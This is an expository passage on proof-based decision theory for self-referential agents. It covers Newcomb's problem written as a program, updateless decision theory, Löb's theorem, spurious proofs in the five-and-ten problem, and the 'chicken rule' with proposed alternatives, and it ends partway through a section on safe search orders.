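# The chicken rule and modal decision theory for proof-searching agents

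## Agents that choose by searching for proofs

Decision theory is the study of which action an agent should take, given what it wants and what it has reason to believe. Most versions place the agent outside the situation it reasons about and assume a known consequence for each action. Proof-based decision theory instead models the agent as a computer program inside a larger program that represents the situation. The agent chooses by searching for mathematical proofs about what follows from each action. Contributors to the online forum LessWrong began this work around 2009, and the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a research group in Berkeley, later took it up. A program that can examine itself can sometimes prove things about its own behaviour, and some valid proofs of this kind lead it to choose badly. Two ideas from this work deal with that problem. The chicken rule tells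 the agent to immediately take any action it can prove it will not take, and modal decision theory restates proof-searching agents in the logic of provability.

### Newcomb's problem as a program

The usual test case is Newcomb's problem, which the philosopher Robert Nozick first published in 1969. A predictor puts $1,000 in one box. It puts $1,000,000 in a second, closed box if it has predicted that the agent will take only that box, and otherwise leaves the second box empty. The agent then takes either the second box alone ("one-boxing") or both boxes ("two-boxing"). The predictor is extremely reliable, and the contents of the boxes are fixed before the agent chooses.

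Causal decision theory, the standard academic view, scores an action by what it causes. It recommends two-boxing because the agent's choice can't change what is in the boxes, so taking both always yields $1,000 more than taking one. Schwarz (2018), in *On Functional Decision Theory*, defends two-boxing even when the boxes are transparent, while granting that almost all one-boxers get a million dollars and most two-boxers get $1,000. Soares and Fallenstein (2014), in *Toward Idealized Decision Theory*, treat this gap as a defect in causal decision theory, because the theory prescribes low-scoring actions when high-scoring ones are available. Proof-based decision theory is consistent with their view, and its agents are supposed to one-box.

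Vladimir Slepnev (2011), in *A model of UDT with a halting oracle*, wrote the problem as a short program U that calls the agent, a program A, twice. With the variables renamed it looks like this, where 1 means one-boxing and 2 means two-boxing:

```
def U():
    prediction = A()
    closed_box = 1000000 if prediction == 1 else 0
    choice = A()
    return closed_box if choice == 1 else closed_box + 1000
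```

The first call is the prediction and the second is the actual choice. A is deterministic and takes no input, so both calls return the same value and the prediction is always correct. Only two of the four conceivable payoffs are therefore possible: $1,000,000 if A returns 1, and $1,000 if A returns 2. A payoff of $1,001,000 would require A to return different answers on the two calls.

U also takes no input, and its code fixes its output as a single number, just as the expression "7 × 8" fixes 56. In an earlier post, *What a reduction of “could” could look like* (2010), Slepnev described the agent's task as "controlling" the output of a bigger program that contains it, where the agent has the source code of both and there is no uncertainty. It is not obvious that this makes sense, because A will return one particular value, and it is unclear what it could mean for A to compare that value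 with another.

### How the agent gets its own code, and why it cannot just run U

To reason about U, A needs U's full text, which includes A's own text. A can obtain its own text without containing a complete copy of itself, using a standard programming technique called quining. The programmer writes a program text with a gap in it, and the program's first step is to fill the gap with a quoted copy of that same gapped text. The result is the program's whole source code, including the gap-filling step, which the program can then use in any computation. Kleene's second recursion theorem generalizes this: for any computable procedure that takes a program text as input, some program carries out that procedure on its own text. Soares and Fallenstein, in *Two Attempts to Formalize Counterpossible Reasoning in Deterministic Settings*, use the theorem to show that an agent defined in terms of its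 own description exists.

A has U's source code but cannot choose an action by running it, because U begins by calling A. A would then run U again, and neither program would ever return.

A commenter on Slepnev's 2010 post proposed a better shortcut, which is to replace each call to A inside U with a constant, run the resulting program for each possible constant, and choose the one that gives the highest payoff. This works on the program above, and Slepnev conceded that his own method added little in such cases. The shortcut fails when the predictor instead runs A2, a program written differently from A that always gives the same answer. Replacing only the visible call to A changes the choice but leaves the prediction fixed, so two-boxing always comes out $1,000 ahead, as it does in causal decision theory. An agent that searches for proofs can do better without being told where its copies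 are, because if A2 provably returns the same value as A, a proof about U can use that fact.

### Updateless decision theory and the choice of "if"

The idea that an agent should count every copy of its computation as responding to its choice predates the proof-searching version. In Yudkowsky's timeless decision theory, summarised in *Ingredients of Timeless Decision Theory* (2009), an agent chooses as though it controlled the logical output of an abstract computation, wherever that computation runs. In the same month, Wei Dai's *Towards a New Decision Theory* (2009) set out what came to be called updateless decision theory (UDT). Dai imagines an algorithm S that has access to its own source code and must produce an output Y from an input X. To choose Y, S should work out what follows from its returning Y on input X. Every program that calls S with X will receive Y, and every program logically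 equivalent to S will also return Y. S then picks the output with the best consequences across all the programs covered by its preferences.

The word "updateless" refers to how UDT handles observations. One of Dai's examples has a coin flip and an agent with $100. On heads, someone asks the agent for the $100. On tails, a predictor pays $10,000 if the agent would have handed the money over on heads. An agent that reasons only from what it has seen will refuse on heads, since paying gains it nothing any more. UDT evaluates the whole policy. If the predictor is perfect, paying leaves the agent with nothing on heads and $10,100 on tails, an average of $5,050, against $100 for refusing. So it pays. McAllister (2011), in *Wei Dai's Updateless Decision Theory*, puts the rule as a formula: choose the mapping f from inputs to outputs that maximises

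EU(f) = Σ M(f, E) · V(E),

where E ranges over possible histories, V(E) is the value of a history, and M(f, E) is how likely that history is if the algorithm implements f. In Newcomb's problem the agent receives no input, and choosing a policy is the same as choosing an action.

The difficulty lies entirely in M. Dai assigned it to a "mathematical intuition" subroutine and did not specify how that subroutine works. A deterministic algorithm implements exactly one mapping, so for every other f, the question "what if it implemented f?" assumes something logically impossible. Philosophers call conditionals with impossible premises counterpossibles. Classical logic does not directly help evaluate them, because everything follows from a contradiction.

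Slepnev's 2010 post offered the first concrete replacement for the subroutine, building, by his account, on Vladimir Nesov's notion of "ambient control", which in turn built on Dai. His agent searches through all proofs up to some maximum length for theorems of the form

A() = a → U() = u,

notes which action a goes with the largest u it has found, and returns that action. The arrow is the material implication of ordinary logic, which is false only when the left side is true and the right side false. For Newcomb's problem the two theorems that matter have very short proofs. Assume A() = 1, put 1 in for both calls in U's text, and the result is 1,000,000. Assume A() = 2, do the same, and the result is 1,000. Neither proof looks inside A. The agent compares the two numbers and one-boxes.

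Material implication is a weak notion of "if", and no one would accept it as an analysis of "if I had caught the train", but it has practical advantages for an agent that chooses by searching for proofs. Proof systems already contain it, a machine can check the proofs, and a proof can show that a program is a copy of the agent even when its code is disguised. Soares and Fallenstein apply the same method to a Prisoner's Dilemma between two identical programs. Each gets 2 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect, while a lone defector gets 3 and a lone cooperator gets 0. Because the programs are identical, they make the same move, so "cooperate" provably gives 2 and "defect" provably gives 1. Soares and Fallenstein's agent checks outcomes from the best downwards, so it cooperates.

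Slepnev also argued that the false left sides do no harm. Most of the implications the agent compares are about actions it will not take, and are true for that reason alone. But the agent acts on the implication it chooses, which makes that implication's left side true. If the proof system proves only truths, the agent must then get the utility stated on the right side.

A reader pointed out under the post that this argument covers only the action the agent takes. Suppose the search finds proofs of "A() = 1 → U() = 5" and "A() = 2 → U() = 1000". The agent returns 2 and gets 1,000, but nothing in the argument shows that returning 1 would have given 5. If A does not return 1, then "A() = 1 → U() = u" is true for every u. A proof that rests only on the action not being taken (a spurious proof) therefore gives no information about what the action would have achieved.

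### Peano arithmetic and the limits of what it proves

Whether the agent finds such proofs depends on its proof system. The standard choice is Peano arithmetic (PA), an axiom system for the natural numbers. It has axioms for zero, the successor operation, addition and multiplication, plus an induction axiom for every formula φ: if φ holds of 0, and holds of n + 1 whenever it holds of n, then it holds of every number.

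PA can express claims about programs because Gödel found a way to code them as numbers. If we assign a number to each formula and each finite sequence of formulas, "this sequence is a proof of that formula" becomes an arithmetical relation between two numbers. Program texts and computations can be coded the same way. "A() = 1 → U() = 1000000" is therefore a sentence of arithmetic, and so is "PA proves φ", which logicians write □φ. When an ordinary program halts with a certain output, PA proves that it does, since writing out the computation step by step amounts to a proof.

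A proof system is consistent if it never proves both a sentence and its negation. An inconsistent system proves every sentence, so an agent relying on one would find a proof that any action yields any utility. Soundness is a stronger condition, which requires everything the system proves to be true. A sound system is consistent because a sentence and its negation can't both be true. Yudkowsky (2020), in *(The Cartoon Guide to) Löb's Theorem*, bases confidence in PA's soundness on experience, since everything PA has proved so far has turned out to be true. Most logicians would add that its axioms are plainly true of the natural numbers.

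PA itself cannot supply even the weaker assurance. Gödel's second incompleteness theorem, in the form that the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Gödel’s Incompleteness Theorems* gives it, states that no consistent system containing enough elementary arithmetic proves its own consistency. The argument runs through a sentence G for which PA proves

G ↔ ¬□G.

Such a G exists by the diagonal lemma, the arithmetical counterpart of quining. If PA proved G, it would also prove □G, because PA can verify any particular proof, and it would prove ¬□G by the equivalence. So if PA is consistent, it does not prove G. PA can formalize this argument, so it proves ¬□⊥ → ¬□G, where ⊥ is a falsehood such as 0 = 1 and ¬□⊥ expresses PA's consistency. By the equivalence, PA also proves ¬□⊥ → G. A proof of ¬□⊥ would therefore yield a proof of G, so if PA is consistent, it does not prove ¬□⊥.

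The theorem also gives an example of a system that is consistent but unsound, namely PA with the added axiom □⊥, the claim that PA is inconsistent. The system is consistent because PA cannot refute □⊥, but it is unsound because □⊥ is false.

Readers commenting on Slepnev's 2010 post worked out that finding the two Newcomb proofs is not enough to predict that a proof-searching agent will one-box. One must also know that PA has no proof that two-boxing yields more than a million. But "PA does not prove A() = 2 → U() = 2000000" implies that PA is consistent, since an inconsistent PA would prove everything. An outsider who assumes that PA is sound can complete the prediction. PA cannot do so by this route, because a consistent PA cannot prove its own consistency, and this lets the agent go on treating both actions as open.

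The 2010 design had an awkward feature, a maximum proof length. Slepnev called it a "magic constant", a number in the agent's code that nothing in the problem determines. But without a limit, a search for a proof that doesn't exist never ends, and no computable procedure can determine in every case whether a proof exists. His 2011 model, whose basic idea he credited to Nesov and himself jointly, gives the agent a provability oracle, an idealised device that correctly determines whether the chosen system proves any given sentence. A device that decides whether programs halt would be enough, since it could be applied to a program that lists all proofs and stops if it finds one of that sentence. No such device can be built. Soares and Fallenstein call the requirement "forgivable" because the aim is to define what choosing the best action means, and a definition needn't be runnable. The oracle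 also changes what PA can prove about the agent. PA can prove what an ordinary terminating program outputs, but an agent with an oracle may act on the fact that no proof exists, which PA often cannot prove. In this setting, Nesov saw that the results became much cleaner with the chicken rule, which he had worked out that April.

### Löb's theorem

The formula □φ → φ means that if there is a proof of φ in PA, then φ. Martin Löb showed in 1955 that PA proves this formula only when it already proves φ, rather than for every φ, as one might expect.

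Löb's theorem follows from Gödel's second incompleteness theorem. Suppose PA proves □φ → φ, and let T be PA with ¬φ as an extra axiom. T proves ¬φ, so it also proves ¬□φ, the claim that PA does not prove φ. PA proves φ exactly when T is inconsistent, because a proof of φ contradicts the added axiom, and a contradiction derived from ¬φ is a proof of φ. This equivalence is elementary enough for T to prove, so T proves its own consistency. By Gödel's theorem, only an inconsistent system does that, so T is inconsistent and PA proves φ.

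Schwarz's textbook *Logic, Computability, and Incompleteness* gives the direct proof of Löb's theorem, which resembles a well-known sham proof that Santa Claus exists. Let S be a sentence that PA proves equivalent to □S → φ. If PA proves S, then it proves □S → φ. It also proves □S, because it can verify the proof of S, so it proves φ. This reasoning can be carried out inside PA, so PA proves □S → □φ. Together with the assumption that PA proves □φ → φ, this gives □S → φ, which is equivalent to S, so PA proves S. PA therefore proves □S, and hence φ.

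Let B be a program that asks the oracle whether PA proves B() = 1, then returns 1 if the answer is yes and 2 if it is no. Löb's theorem rules out the output 2, although either output seems stable at first. PA proves □(B() = 1) → B() = 1 from B's code, so by the theorem it proves B() = 1, the oracle answers yes, and B returns 1. MIRI's *New report* (2015) attributes the frequent citations of Löb's 1955 theorem in MIRI's papers to this kind of self-reference, in which an algorithm treats its own output as part of the universe. An agent that takes an action whenever it finds a suitable proof about that action is built much like B, and the proofs it finds may exist only because of what it would do on finding them.

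## How a valid proof can lead to the worse action

A material implication is true whenever its antecedent is false, so if the agent does not take action a, then A() = a → U() = u is true for every number u. These truths alone do no harm, because the agent acts only on what PA proves, and PA does not prove every truth. But if PA proves that the agent will not take a, it also proves A() = a → U() = u for every u, which gives the agent spurious proofs about the payoff of a. Conversely, if PA proves two different payoffs for the same action, it also proves that the agent does not take that action, since taking it would produce a contradiction. A commenter under the LessWrong post *Controlling constant programs* pointed out that this "breaks our algorithm".

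PA can prove that an action has a low payoff even when the agent had no good reason to reject it. The proofs are about the agent's own code, and which proofs the agent finds determines what it does. The agent can therefore reject an action because it found a proof that the payoff is low, even though that proof works only because the agent rejects the action.

### The five-and-ten problem

In the standard example, which is deliberately trivial, an agent can take a $5 bill or a $10 bill and wants as much money as possible. U returns the amount the agent takes. PA proves A() = 5 → U() = 5 and A() = 10 → U() = 10 directly from U's code, and an agent that found both proofs would take the $10.

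Gary Drescher described a forerunner of the problem in a 2009 comment under *Ingredients of Timeless Decision Theory*. His agent has actions worth 1, 2, 3 and so on, and has worked out that one of them is worth 7. It then considers the action worth 6 and argues, "I maximise utility and could have had 7, so if I choose this one, it must be worth at least 7." The inference is sound, but its conclusion contradicts the fact that the action is worth 6. The LessWrong wiki's entry *5-and-10* has the same argument with dollar bills, and a different argument under the same name. In the second argument, the agent knows it will never take the $5. Taking the $5 therefore implies an arbitrarily large payoff, so the agent takes it.

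An agent with a sound proof system can still underrate the action it rejects, although, by Slepnev's 2010 argument, it can't overrate the action it takes.

*UDT with Known Search Order* (Benson-Tilsen, 2014) explains how this happens. For each action a, the agent looks for a proof of the form A() = a → U() = u and records the payoff u. It then takes the action with the highest recorded payoff. Stars mark the two steps that need special knowledge.

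1. PA proves A() = 5 → U() = 5, from U's code.
2. So PA proves □(A() = 5 → U() = 5).
3. (*) PA proves that the agent finds this proof, and so credits the $5 bill with a payoff of 5.
4. PA proves □(A() = 5) → □(A() ≠ 10), because the agent cannot return two values.
5. So PA proves □(A() = 5) → □(A() = 10 → U() = 0), because a false left side implies anything.
6. (*) PA proves that if □(A() = 5), the agent finds the proof of A() = 10 → U() = 0, and so credits the $10 bill with nothing.
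7. PA proves □(A() = 5) → A() = 5, because an agent comparing 5 with 0 takes the $5.
8. By Löb's theorem, PA proves A() = 5.

Since PA is sound, the agent does take the $5. The unstarred steps about provability use two standard facts: if PA proves φ, then it proves □φ, and PA proves □(φ → ψ) → (□φ → □ψ). *The Unprovability of Consistency*, a chapter of Schwarz's textbook, lists both among the Hilbert-Bernays-Löb conditions.

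The starred steps go from "a proof exists" to "the agent finds that proof", which is a much stronger claim. If PA proves A() ≠ 10, then it proves every payoff for the $10 bill, including 0, 10 and a million. The agent keeps only one of them. To conclude that it keeps 0, PA must be able to prove that the search reaches 0 before any other payoff. Benson-Tilsen points out that the starred steps can't always be available, because then the same argument with the bills exchanged would prove A() = 10, and PA would be inconsistent.

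### How the search order decides the outcome

To make "finding" precise, Benson-Tilsen gives the agent a provability oracle and a fixed list of payoffs for each action. The agent goes down each list and records the first payoff that PA proves the action implies. It then takes the action with the highest recorded payoff. Because the oracle lets the agent find any proof that exists, the order of each list determines which payoff it records.

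Suppose the list for the $5 bill begins with 1 and the list for the $10 bill begins with 0, though neither number is a true payoff.

For the $5 bill, the agent records a payoff of either 1 or 5, and PA can prove this. PA proves the true payoff, 5, so the agent stops at 5 or earlier in its list. If it stops earlier, PA has proved two different payoffs for the same action, so PA proves A() ≠ 5. PA then proves every payoff for the $5 bill, including 1, which is first in the list, so the agent stops at 1.

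Now suppose that PA proves A() ≠ 10. It then proves A() = 10 → U() = 0, and since 0 is the first payoff on the list for the $10 bill, the agent records 0. It has recorded at least 1 for the $5 bill, so it takes the $5, and A() ≠ 10 is true. All this follows from the agent's code, so PA proves

□(A() ≠ 10) → A() ≠ 10.

By Löb's theorem, PA proves A() ≠ 10, so the supposition is correct. The agent records 0 for the $10 bill and 5 for the $5 bill, so it takes the $5 bill.

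If we exchange the two starting payoffs, so that the agent checks 0 first for the $5 bill and 1 first for the $10 bill, it takes the $10. By the same argument with the bills exchanged, PA proves A() ≠ 5, and the agent records 0 for the $5 bill and 10 for the $10 bill. The agent now takes the right bill, but its reason is no better than before, because taking the $5 would not have paid 0 either.

The same problem can arise with an ordinary search order, in which the agent checks 0, 1, 2 and so on for both bills. If PA proves A() ≠ 10, the agent records 0 for the $10 bill and either 0 or 5 for the $5 bill. If its code breaks ties in favour of the $5 bill, it takes the $5 in both cases, and Löb's theorem again implies that PA does prove A() ≠ 10. If its code breaks ties in favour of the $10 bill, the same argument with the bills swapped shows that it takes the $10. Whether the agent gets the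 better bill therefore depends on a tie-breaking rule that a programmer would probably choose without much thought.

Benson-Tilsen proves a general result that determines the agent's choice among any number of actions. With two actions and no ties, the agent takes the worse one exactly when the first payoff it checks for the better action is lower than both the first payoff it checks for the worse action and the worse action's actual payoff.

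Some designs fail regardless of the order in which they search for proofs. *Embedded Agency* (Demski and Garrabrant, 2019) presents the problem with an agent that takes the $10 by default. The agent first spends some time looking for a proof of a sentence of the form "A() = 5 → U() = x and A() = 10 → U() = y" with x greater than y, and takes the $5 if it finds one. Any such proof leads to the same action, so it doesn't matter which comes first. Let P be the sentence with x = 5 and y = 0. If the agent finds a proof of P, it takes the $5. The first half of P is then true because U() = 5, and the second half is true because the agent did not take the $10. So a proof of P would make P true, and by Löb's theorem P is provable. The agent therefore takes the $5 if its search runs long enough, although it would have taken the $10 by default if it had stopped searching earlier.

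In *The 5-and-10 problem and the tiling agents formalism*, a note from a December 2013 MIRI workshop, Fallenstein traces the failure to the comparison between actions. An agent whose only goal is to reach a fixed threshold, say a payoff of at least 7, can act as soon as it proves that some action achieves it. It never needs a payoff for an action it doesn't take. This makes it safe in the five-and-ten problem, but it has no reason to seek a payoff above its threshold.

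The problem can also affect agents that don't maximise. Realistic agents can rarely prove that an action is the best one available, so Fallenstein proposed the "meliorizer", an agent with a fallback action that it abandons only if it finds a proof that some other action has a higher payoff. A meliorizer still needs a payoff for the fallback, and it can reject the fallback based on a proof that works only because it rejects the fallback. Demski and Garrabrant's agent is a meliorizer whose fallback is the $10.

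### A malicious proof searcher

Fallenstein was the first to point out that spurious proofs were a problem for UDT, and others asked for a formal example. Slepnev (posting as cousin_it, 2012) gave one in *An example of self-fulfilling spurious proofs in UDT*, where the agent gets its proofs from a separate program. U is 5 if the agent returns 1 and 10 otherwise. The agent A receives a proof as input and checks it. If the proof validly shows that some action a yields u and that not taking a yields at most u, A returns a. Otherwise, A decides by its own means.

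This agent seems careful because it requires a proof that the recommended action is the best one and verifies the proof itself.

A proof can't be long enough to contain statements about what A does when given that proof, so Slepnev has a program Q output the proof and has the statements refer to Q instead. Let X be the sentence "if A returns 1 when given Q's output, then U returns 5; and if A returns anything else, then U returns at most 5". Q goes through all proofs in order until it finds a proof of X, then outputs that proof. X and Q are defined in terms of each other, which quining permits.

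If X has a proof, Q finds it, and A checks it and returns 1. U then returns 5, so the first half of X is true. The second half is true because A does not return anything else. PA can prove from the three programs that if X has a proof, then X is true, so by Löb's theorem X has a proof. Q outputs that proof, and A returns 1 and gets 5 when it could have had 10.

Nesov, commenting on the post, pointed out that an ordinary proof search accepts any suitable proof, including the natural one that derives the payoffs from U's code, while Q rejects natural proofs and keeps searching for the spurious one. Q finds it because A will act on that proof. Slepnev concluded that an agent cannot safely rely on just any source of valid mathematical arguments, because valid arguments can lead it to choose arbitrary actions.

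The example depends on A leaving the search to a program built to mislead it. One reader asked whether a suitably written U could also mislead an agent that runs its own search and takes the shortest proofs first. Slepnev said he did not know, but he was more worried about accidents. Suppose U performs a long computation before it pays out the 10. The natural proof that the better action pays 10 has to work through that computation, so it gets longer, while the spurious proof can skip the computation and stays about as short as before. An agent that tries to save time by starting with the actions that seem likely to have short proofs may then find the spurious proof first. Benson-Tilsen's later results make such an accident look even more likely, at least for agents with an oracle, because an ordinary fixed search order is enough to cause it in those agents.

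### Why checking the proofs does not help

Everything PA proves in these cases is true. When the agent takes the $5, "A() = 10 → U() = 0" and "A() = 10 → U() = 10" are both true sentences of arithmetic because the agent doesn't take the $10, and PA proves both. A more careful proof checker would accept both proofs, and the Löb argument would still work if PA were replaced with a stronger sound system. Demski and Garrabrant stress that more thinking doesn't remove the error, and experience may not either, because an agent that never takes the $10 doesn't observe its payoff.

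People can have equally odd beliefs about actions they know they won't take. In Demski and Garrabrant's example, someone certain of taking the $10 might suppose that they would have to be blind to take the $5. That belief is harmless, because they take the $10 anyway. The formal agent, however, can end up certain of taking the $5 and with an absurd belief about the $10.

The obvious remedy is to have the agent ignore spurious implications, but it needs a test to identify them. In *A model of UDT with a halting oracle*, Slepnev called them "silly", as opposed to "serious", and admitted that nobody could say exactly how the two differed. A reader suggested calling an implication silly if its shortest proof works by refuting its left side or proving its right side. Slepnev replied that he could create Löbian traps for this criterion by adjusting the formal system to make some proofs longer than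 others. Any guarantee that the agent behaves well would then depend on details of how the system lists its proofs, and he knew of no general way to reason about those details.

The same reader also suggested trusting a proof if it never uses A's code. The natural proofs in Newcomb's problem and the five-and-ten problem both meet this condition. But the reader suspected, correctly, that it was stricter than necessary. If U contains a disguised copy of the agent, any proof that the copy returns the same value as the agent has to use the agent's code. Finding such copies was the main reason for using proofs.

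Proof length alone doesn't reliably separate genuine consequences from spurious ones either. In Slepnev's example with the long computation, a spurious proof can be much shorter than the natural one. Demski and Garrabrant make the same point about any world program rewritten to be harder to predict without changing what it does. A commenter on *A model of UDT without proof limits* added that when the competing proofs are close in length, the distinction isn't natural anyway. *A Counterexample to an Informal Conjecture on Proof Length and Logical Counterfactuals* also gives a counterexample to the more general conjecture that genuine consequences have shorter proofs.

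Spurious proofs also can't be identified by whether they lead to the worse action, because some lead to the better one. If the long computation in Slepnev's example ended in a payoff of 0 instead of 10, returning 1 would be the right choice, and the agent might return 1 because of the spurious proof. The chicken rule avoids the need to identify spurious proofs by stopping PA from proving that the agent will not take a given action.

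## The chicken rule and whether it can be avoided

The rule is a single step at the start of the agent's program. Slepnev's December 2011 post, *A model of UDT with a halting oracle*, gives the whole agent in three steps, where S is the agent's proof system, for instance PA:

1. If S proves A() ≠ a for some action a, return a.
2. For each action a, find a payoff u such that S proves A() = a → U() = u. If some action has no such payoff, give up.
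3. Return the action with the highest payoff found in step 2.

Slepnev called step 1 "play chicken with the universe", after the game in which two drivers head at each other and the one who swerves loses. If S proves that the agent will not take an action, the agent takes it, so S has proved a falsehood.

Nesov contributed step 1. His original wording, from April 2011, was "To avoid confusion, immediately perform any action that implies absurdity". An action a implies absurdity when S can derive a contradiction from A() = a, or equivalently, when S proves A() ≠ a. Nesov wrote this for agents without an oracle, while people on a decision theory mailing list were trying various conditions to show that an agent would find the intended proofs. He suggested it for the oracle setting a few days before the December post, in reply to Slepnev's thought experiment.

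### Why the agent one-boxes

One of the two lemmas in the proof for Newcomb's problem is that S proves A() = 1 → U() = 1,000,000 and A() = 2 → U() = 1,000. The short proofs of these implications use U's code and don't depend on A's, so they still hold when A is given a new first step.

The other lemma is that S proves no other payoff for either action. Suppose S also proved A() = 1 → U() = 42. S would then have proved two different payoffs for action 1, so it would prove A() ≠ 1. Step 1 would make the agent return 1, or return 2 if S also proved A() ≠ 2 and the agent tested 2 first. Either way, the agent would take an action that S proves it does not take, which is impossible if S is sound.

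So if S is sound, step 1 finds nothing, step 2 finds the payoffs 1,000,000 and 1,000, and step 3 returns 1. The order of the search no longer matters, because each action has only one provable payoff. Slepnev noted that the same proof works for many other toy problems, such as the Prisoner's Dilemma between identical programs.

It also works for the five-and-ten problem, where it blocks the Löbian argument. That argument needed PA to prove □(A() ≠ 10) → A() ≠ 10, meaning that a proof that the agent leaves the $10 would cause it to leave the $10. If the agent plays chicken and tests the $10 first, PA instead proves □(A() ≠ 10) → A() = 10, which doesn't have the form Löb's theorem requires.

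Slepnev first wrote that a second payoff would make S inconsistent, and a reader corrected this to "unsound". For S to be inconsistent, it would have to prove A() = 1 as well as A() ≠ 1. But suppose the agent tests 2 before 1. To prove that the agent gets as far as returning 1 in step 1, S would have to prove that S does not disprove 2, and a consistent S can't prove that about itself. (The proof can make do with somewhat less than full soundness, but soundness is the simplest assumption.)

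Another reader pointed out that a program that always returns 1 also solves Newcomb's problem, without any fancy proofs. Slepnev answered that his agent works for many different U's with the same code.

### A step that never runs

If S is sound, step 1 never returns anything, but deleting it can still change what the agent does and lead it to take the $5.

This happens because S proves theorems about A's code, which includes step 1. Without the step, A is a different program, and S proves different theorems about it, possibly including A() ≠ 10. The step affects the agent's choice by changing what S can prove, even though it never runs.

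S also cannot prove that step 1 returns nothing. That statement means that S does not disprove any action, which implies that S is consistent, and a consistent S cannot prove its own consistency. Slepnev confirmed in reply to a reader that S cannot prove the lemma ruling out further payoffs. S therefore cannot complete the argument that the agent one-boxes, and none of its theorems rules out either action.

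Nesov (2012), in *Predictability of Decisions and the Diagonal Method*, calls step 1 a diagonal step and compares it with the proof that the halting problem is unsolvable. If some program could decide whether any given program halts, one could write a program that runs this predictor on itself and does the opposite of the prediction, so no such predictor exists. The agent likewise does the opposite of what its own proof system, PA, predicts. Unlike the halting predictor, PA exists, and if it is sound it proves no false predictions, so it must prove none about the agent's decision. In Nesov's description, the agent makes itself just complicated enough that its own proof system can't prove what it will decide.

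This requires the oracle. An ordinary program can at most ensure that it doesn't find a proof of its own output before it decides. Nesov's version of the rule for such programs covers only a limited part of the proof search.

The rule blocks only unconditional predictions of the agent's action. PA still proves what follows if the agent one-boxes and what follows if it two-boxes, which is all the agent needs to choose. In the comments, Nesov suggested that control might be defined this way, so that an agent controls an event if the event is unpredictable by itself but predictable given the agent's decision. The contents of the closed box fit this definition, because PA can't prove that the box is full but can prove that it is full if the agent one-boxes.

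One reader of Slepnev's post objected that the proof undermines itself, because any system that can carry it out concludes that A() = 1, and therefore that A() ≠ 2, so the rule should make the agent return 2. But the rule responds only to proofs in S, and the proof about the agent relies on the soundness of S, which S cannot prove. Someone working in ZFC, the standard axiom system for set theory, can prove that PA is sound and therefore that an agent using PA one-boxes. An agent could also use ZFC as its S. It would one-box too if ZFC is sound, but proving that it does would take assumptions beyond ZFC.

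### What "optimal" means for this agent

Slepnev thought the main gain was a definition of optimality. The agent returns whatever action S proves to be optimal, if there is one. Because S proves only one payoff for each action, the comparison is well defined and doesn't depend on a maximum proof length, a search order, or anything else in the agent's design except S. U is still deterministic and still contains the agent, but S can't derive the agent's action.

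A commenter pointed out that since S does not refute A() = a for any action a, adding A() = a to S as an axiom gives a consistent theory for each action, which describes what would happen if the agent took it. The commenter at first thought that this solved a long-standing problem about counterfactuals. According to a less enthusiastic follow-up comment, one can get the same theories by replacing A with an equivalent program that S can't analyse, but this requires finding every copy of A inside U, which is the hard part of the problem.

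Step 2 fails if some action has no provable payoff. Slepnev admitted that it is easy to write a U that causes this, and that his post only proves it won't happen for one particular U and outlines the argument for similar ones. A reader proposed giving such actions a payoff of 0. Slepnev agreed that the modified agent would run, but he was uncomfortable calling it optimal. Such problems often come from games between players in asymmetrical positions, and he had no good solution for those.

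He hoped that the universes in which the agent never gives up would roughly match the "fair" problems, in which the payoff depends only on what the agent does. He offered no strong argument for this, and the match is loose at best. If U reads A's source code and fines any program that contains the chicken rule, the problem is clearly unfair, but S can still prove the payoff of each action, so the agent compares the payoffs as usual instead of giving up. Slepnev thought such problems made poor tests anyway, since for any decision theory someone can devise a problem that punishes it.

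### Attempts to do without the rule

Several readers of Slepnev's post looked for a less drastic alternative to the chicken rule. One suggested removing step 1 and having the agent choose the best action among those that S does not disprove. Another objected that such an agent is a fatalist, because it asks what the laws of nature imply it will do when it should ask what to do.

Löb's theorem shows that this fatalism can make the agent take the $5 however much the other bill is worth. The code has to specify what happens if S disproves every action, so suppose that the agent then takes the $5. If PA proves A() ≠ 10, the agent takes the $5, either because that is the only action left or because no action is left. PA can prove this conditional, so by Löb's theorem it proves A() ≠ 10. The agent therefore takes the $5 because of a default that was never supposed to matter.

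Another proposal was to give the agent a very small chance of acting at random, so that no action is impossible. Slepnev replied that people on the mailing list had already discussed this, and that it works only if all copies of the agent randomise together, which he considered unrealistic in problems like the Prisoner's Dilemma. Suppose the agent normally one-boxes, but it and the predictor's copy of it randomise separately. When the agent occasionally two-boxes by accident, the copy has almost certainly still one-boxed, so the closed box is full and two-boxing appears to pay $1,001,000.

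Another suggestion was to evaluate "if the agent took action a" directly. The agent would start from this assumption and add what it knows in a fixed order of priority, discarding anything that produced a contradiction. It would add its own source code last, so it would discard that knowledge. Slepnev hadn't seen the idea before, but he pointed out that the agent must first separate A from the rest of U, which nobody knew how to do when U contains disguised copies of A.

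Benson-Tilsen mentions the simpler option of asking what payoff U would give some other program that returns a. This gives the right answers if payoffs depend only on the action, but he wanted to study agents that can recognise copies of themselves by deduction.

Nesov tried to change the form of the implication in *Consequentialist formal systems* (2012). He replaced the left side, "A() = a", with a statement that something is provable. Write Prf(φ) for "this system proves φ". The system gets a new axiom for each statement φ and payoff u:

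[(Prf(φ) → U = u) and U ≤ u] → φ.

Under the axiom, φ is true if proving φ would lead to the best possible payoff. The agent introduces a symbol B that has no other meaning, and it takes action 1 if the system proves B and action 2 if the system proves not-B. Suppose action 1 yields a payoff of 10, action 2 yields 5, and the payoff U can't exceed 10. A proof of B would lead to a payoff of 10, so the system proves B from the axiom, and the agent takes action 1. A proof that the agent takes action 1 does no harm, because the system is now reasoning about what follows from proofs.

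A reader named Stuart found that these axioms are inconsistent. Let φ be 0 = 1 and let v be a provable upper limit on U. If the system does not prove 0 = 1, then "Prf(0 = 1) → U = v" is true because its left side is false, so the axiom yields 0 = 1. Since 0 ≠ 1, the system proves that it proves 0 = 1, and therefore that it proves every statement. With Prf(φ) established for every φ, each axiom reduces to "U = u → φ". If U has only finitely many possible values, one of those left sides must be true, so the system really does prove everything. The proposal was meant to avoid the problems caused by implications with false left sides, but such an implication made it inconsistent. Nesov accepted the objection and added it to the post. A commenter suggested replacing the axioms with a rule of inference, which the system couldn't use backwards in this way, but Nesov wanted to keep the standard rules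 if he could.

### Which search orders are safe

These failures don't show that the rule is necessary. Benson-Tilsen's 2014 paper has a theorem on this question for the agents with fixed lists of payoffs, an oracle and no chicken step. The theorem assumes that U depends only on the action and that PA proves each action's payoff.

For each action, the agent records either the true payoff, if PA does not disprove the action, or the first payoff on the action's list, if PA disproves it. One action dominates another if both its true payoff and its first listed payoff are higher than the other's first listed payoff.

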